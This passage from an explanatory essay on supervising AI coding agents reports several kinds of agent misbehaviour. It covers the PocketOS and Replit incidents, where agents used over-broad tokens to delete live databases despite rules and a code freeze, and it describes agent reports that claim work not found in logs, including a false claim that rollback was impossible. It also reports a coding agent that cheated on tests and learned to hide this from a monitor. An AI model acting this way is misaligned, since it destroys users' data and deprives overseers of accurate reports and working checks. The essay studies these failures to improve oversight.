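Steps count only if they appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but only reads and edits. If its report claims an edit and a test, both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero and 39% had a positive value. The index rose with the distance between plan and log (correlation 0.55).

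Part of that correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If the log contains the whole plan in order, then any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, and the index can't be above zero. Sessions in which the agent followed its plan were therefore bound to score low. The positive values are better evidence because they mean a report's steps match the plan better than they match the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't interpret them as a sign of intent or as proof that the reports were wrong about the outcome.

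The practical danger for a supervisor is treating a match between the agent's plan and its report as confirmation that the agent carried out the plan. The same model wrote both, and the plan may still have been in its context when it wrote the report.

### The check that failed

The study also tried to measure how many claims were false. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that the rules couldn't classify. To check these judgments, they coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's answers.

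The model judged 66 of the 99 claims supported, and the human coder only 36. They agreed on 55 claims, compared with about 45 expected if each had assigned the same number of verdicts at random. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model judged the agent's claim supported and the human coder did not. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35% of claims lacking support.

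The human coder's figure can't replace it, because the sample contained only claims that the rules had failed to match, which were probably harder to verify than most. A claim can also be true without support in the log. But the failure is a warning to any company that has one AI model check another's reports. A lenient checker would make those reports look more accurate than they are, and the company would find out only by checking a sample by hand.

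Another way to find false reports is to look for developers' complaints, as Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did across 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Problems became less common overall, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. The number of inaccurate self-reports may still have fallen. If problems drop from 100 to 50 per thousand sessions and false reports from 10 to 8, their share rises from 10% to 16%. The method misses every false report that the developer believed.

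### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when a login credential didn't match. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

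The next day, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data soon after.

Crane had asked the agent why it did this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked nor read Railway's documentation. It added: "I violated every principle I was given". His post includes this answer and the deletion command, but not the session's log. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side. The parts of the story rest on very different evidence:

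| Part of the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent sent a deletion command with a valid token, and Railway's system carried it out at once | Crane and Railway agree |
| The token gave access to far more than the task needed | Crane and Railway agree |
| The agent was working in staging and found the token in an unrelated file | Crane's account; Railway confirms only that the token was on the user's machine |
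| The agent deleted the volume to fix the credential problem | The agent's text and Crane; Railway repeats it without giving evidence of its own |
| The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging | The agent's text |
| The agent did not read the documentation first | The agent's text, which the session's log could confirm or refute |

Crane wrote while the data was still missing, and Railway later contradicted him on two points. He thought the backups had been lost with the volume, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. He also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed but that its setup process hadn't made the choice obvious.

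The confession also fits the event less well than it seems to. The only written rule it quotes about irreversible actions covers "git commands", which manage versions of code, but the agent had sent a request to a cloud provider. The agent may still have violated the spirit of the rule. But a company would fix a rule that was too narrow differently from one that the model ignored, and "I violated every principle" doesn't distinguish between these problems.

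Landymore cautioned in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. People retelling the story can easily leave out that caution. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, gives the cause as the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and does not mention that the data was recovered.

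### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration but the data was real, and Replit was using one database for previews, testing and live use.

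In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him rolling back to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version. The rollback worked when he tried it.

This mistake could have done more harm than a false account of motive. Someone who believes recovery is impossible may stop trying, or overwrite the data while building a replacement. But the agent's claim was also much easier to test, since Lemkin only had to try the rollback. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known what he later learned.

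Fortune left open whether the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. If it lacked the information, Replit could fix that by giving it access to a list of backups. At PocketOS, Railway's own dashboard made the backups look unavailable, so ordinary software can give a supervisor the same false impression.

### Why a confession is weak evidence of cause

A model asked to explain an action generates new text from the conversation so far. After a harmful action, that conversation includes the command, the damage, the rules and the user's upset messages, so the model can write a plausible confession whatever caused the action. If the earlier tool calls are still in the conversation, the model can describe them accurately, but it has no separate record of the computation that led to them.

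The question can also affect the answer. Language models often agree with the person they are talking to, and a supervisor who asks "why did you break the rules?" has already assumed that the agent did. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that nobody should expect a chatbot to divide blame accurately for a mistake it played a part in.

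The more likely an agent is to confess to a mistake it didn't make, the less its confession proves. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a wrong guess about staging caused the deletion. If agents confess to guessing in 90% of cases where they guessed and 80% of cases where they didn't, the confession raises the probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

An investigator could estimate the second figure by giving the same log to a model that had nothing to do with the deletion and asking it to explain "its" mistake. If that model writes much the same confession, the original provides little information beyond what is in the log.

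Engineers can still use the confession to decide what to investigate. The PocketOS agent's answer suggests a misunderstanding about which volume was live. They could test this by rerunning the task many times on dummy data, with and without a label marking the volume as "production".

### Reasoning written before the action

A reasoning trace has an advantage over a confession because the model writes it before acting, and the text can affect the action. To test whether traces reveal what influenced an answer, researchers introduce an influence themselves and look for it in the trace.

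In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar test in which hints were added to questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

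These tests may underestimate how informative an agent's reasoning is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long task often requires it to work out intermediate steps in text. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a second model to monitor a coding agent that cheated on its tests. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the agent during training for reasoning that revealed cheating, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it.

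*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that monitors did better with access to the agent's reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors improved further when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. Questions after the event can therefore help, but the researchers measured detection across many test cases where they knew the truth, and a supervisor reading a single confession has no such check.

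A supervisor should give incriminating reasoning more weight than innocent-looking reasoning. A plan in the trace to change a test so that broken code passes is a strong reason to inspect the test, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it is only a weak reason to skip that inspection.

Developers often have little reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a separate reasoning passage. In half of those sessions, the passages were typically 40 characters or shorter, which suggests that the products recorded summaries of the reasoning.

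### Linking claims to the log

One remedy is to attach the evidence to each claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the file or test behind it.

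In one of their two examples, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and its first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that it hadn't dealt with missing points on the route, fixed this and wrote another test. Its final report mentioned one passing run. The links showed which test covered which part of the function, so a reviewer could tell how much that claim showed.

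Kim and colleagues give examples of what such a tool can display, but they didn't test whether it helps people find errors. The tool also relies on a model to judge which evidence supports which claim, and the study of 5,851 sessions found a model far too generous at a similar task. A wrong "supports" link could make a false claim look verified. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records available and call the links an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

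Software can make some of these links without a model's judgment. If a report contains "all tests pass", a simple program can search the log for a test command and its result, and flag the claim if it finds none. This check would have caught the session in which the agent only searched the test files.

### Asking before irreversible actions

A log can't bring back a deleted database, so many designers want agents to ask before they act. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for most high-impact actions, which include deletions, payments and permission changes.

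These questions needn't take much of a supervisor's time. The developers' sessions averaged 61 actions, but a command that looked irreversible came up only about once every five sessions. A supervisor who had to approve only those commands would rarely be interrupted, whereas having to approve every action would be unbearable. For work that is easy to undo, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing the person all the changes together.

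Dangerous actions are hard to identify. The study's search covered patterns such as forced overwrites of shared code, hard resets and recursive deletions. The PocketOS deletion was a web request, so a filter for those three patterns would have missed it. The cloud provider is better placed to recognize the request because its system identifies the command as a volume deletion.

The provider should also write the approval request. If the PocketOS agent really had mistaken the volume for a staging one, its request would probably have been "Delete the staging volume?", and Crane might well have agreed. A request from Railway's system could have included the fact that a live service was using the volume.

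Railway chose a delay instead. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended this to commands sent by programs. A delay doesn't require the person to understand a question in advance, but somebody has to notice the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty, but a deleted archive that nobody opens until the end of the month would be lost.

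There is little evidence on how much confirmation questions help in practice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they corrected those actions. That is a reason to put firm limits on what an agent can do, even if a person also has to approve its actions.

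### Interfaces for checking an agent's work

Another remedy is to make the agent's record easier to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured the effects of doing this in three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent's standard display lists every step with summaries and screenshots.

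In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two extras. The agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished task. People caught the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. An agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan hides them.

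For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged four finished answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

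| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People worked faster with the new interface but caught no more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right than with the old interface.

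The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The interface made the agent's account easier to read, but the ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning rather than an independent check. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the participant still saw a tick.

With 12 participants, both the time saved and the rise in confidence are uncertain. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. In everyday use, people would probably check less, since there is little point in delegating a task and then redoing it.

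### What is known about supervising agents at work

Researchers have run experiments on pilots and drivers for decades, but research on people who supervise AI agents is new and limited. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe most existing work as conceptual. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the work began, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Interviews are good for discovering such habits, but they can't show which ones catch errors.

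People may also be unable to report their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use that effective oversight often lapsed without the user noticing. Its main experiment therefore records where 36 people look and how their bodies respond as they deal with agents whose output is correct, visibly broken or wrong without any sign of it. Yujin Zhang and Daye Nam's *HANSEL* (2026) uses 14 participants to test a tool for checking a web agent's answers against its sources.

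None of these studies follows supervisors through months of largely successful work, when, by Bainbridge's argument, their attention and skill would decline. The large collections of real sessions cover longer periods. They record what the agent did and wrote and what the developer typed or changed, but not whether the developer read the report.
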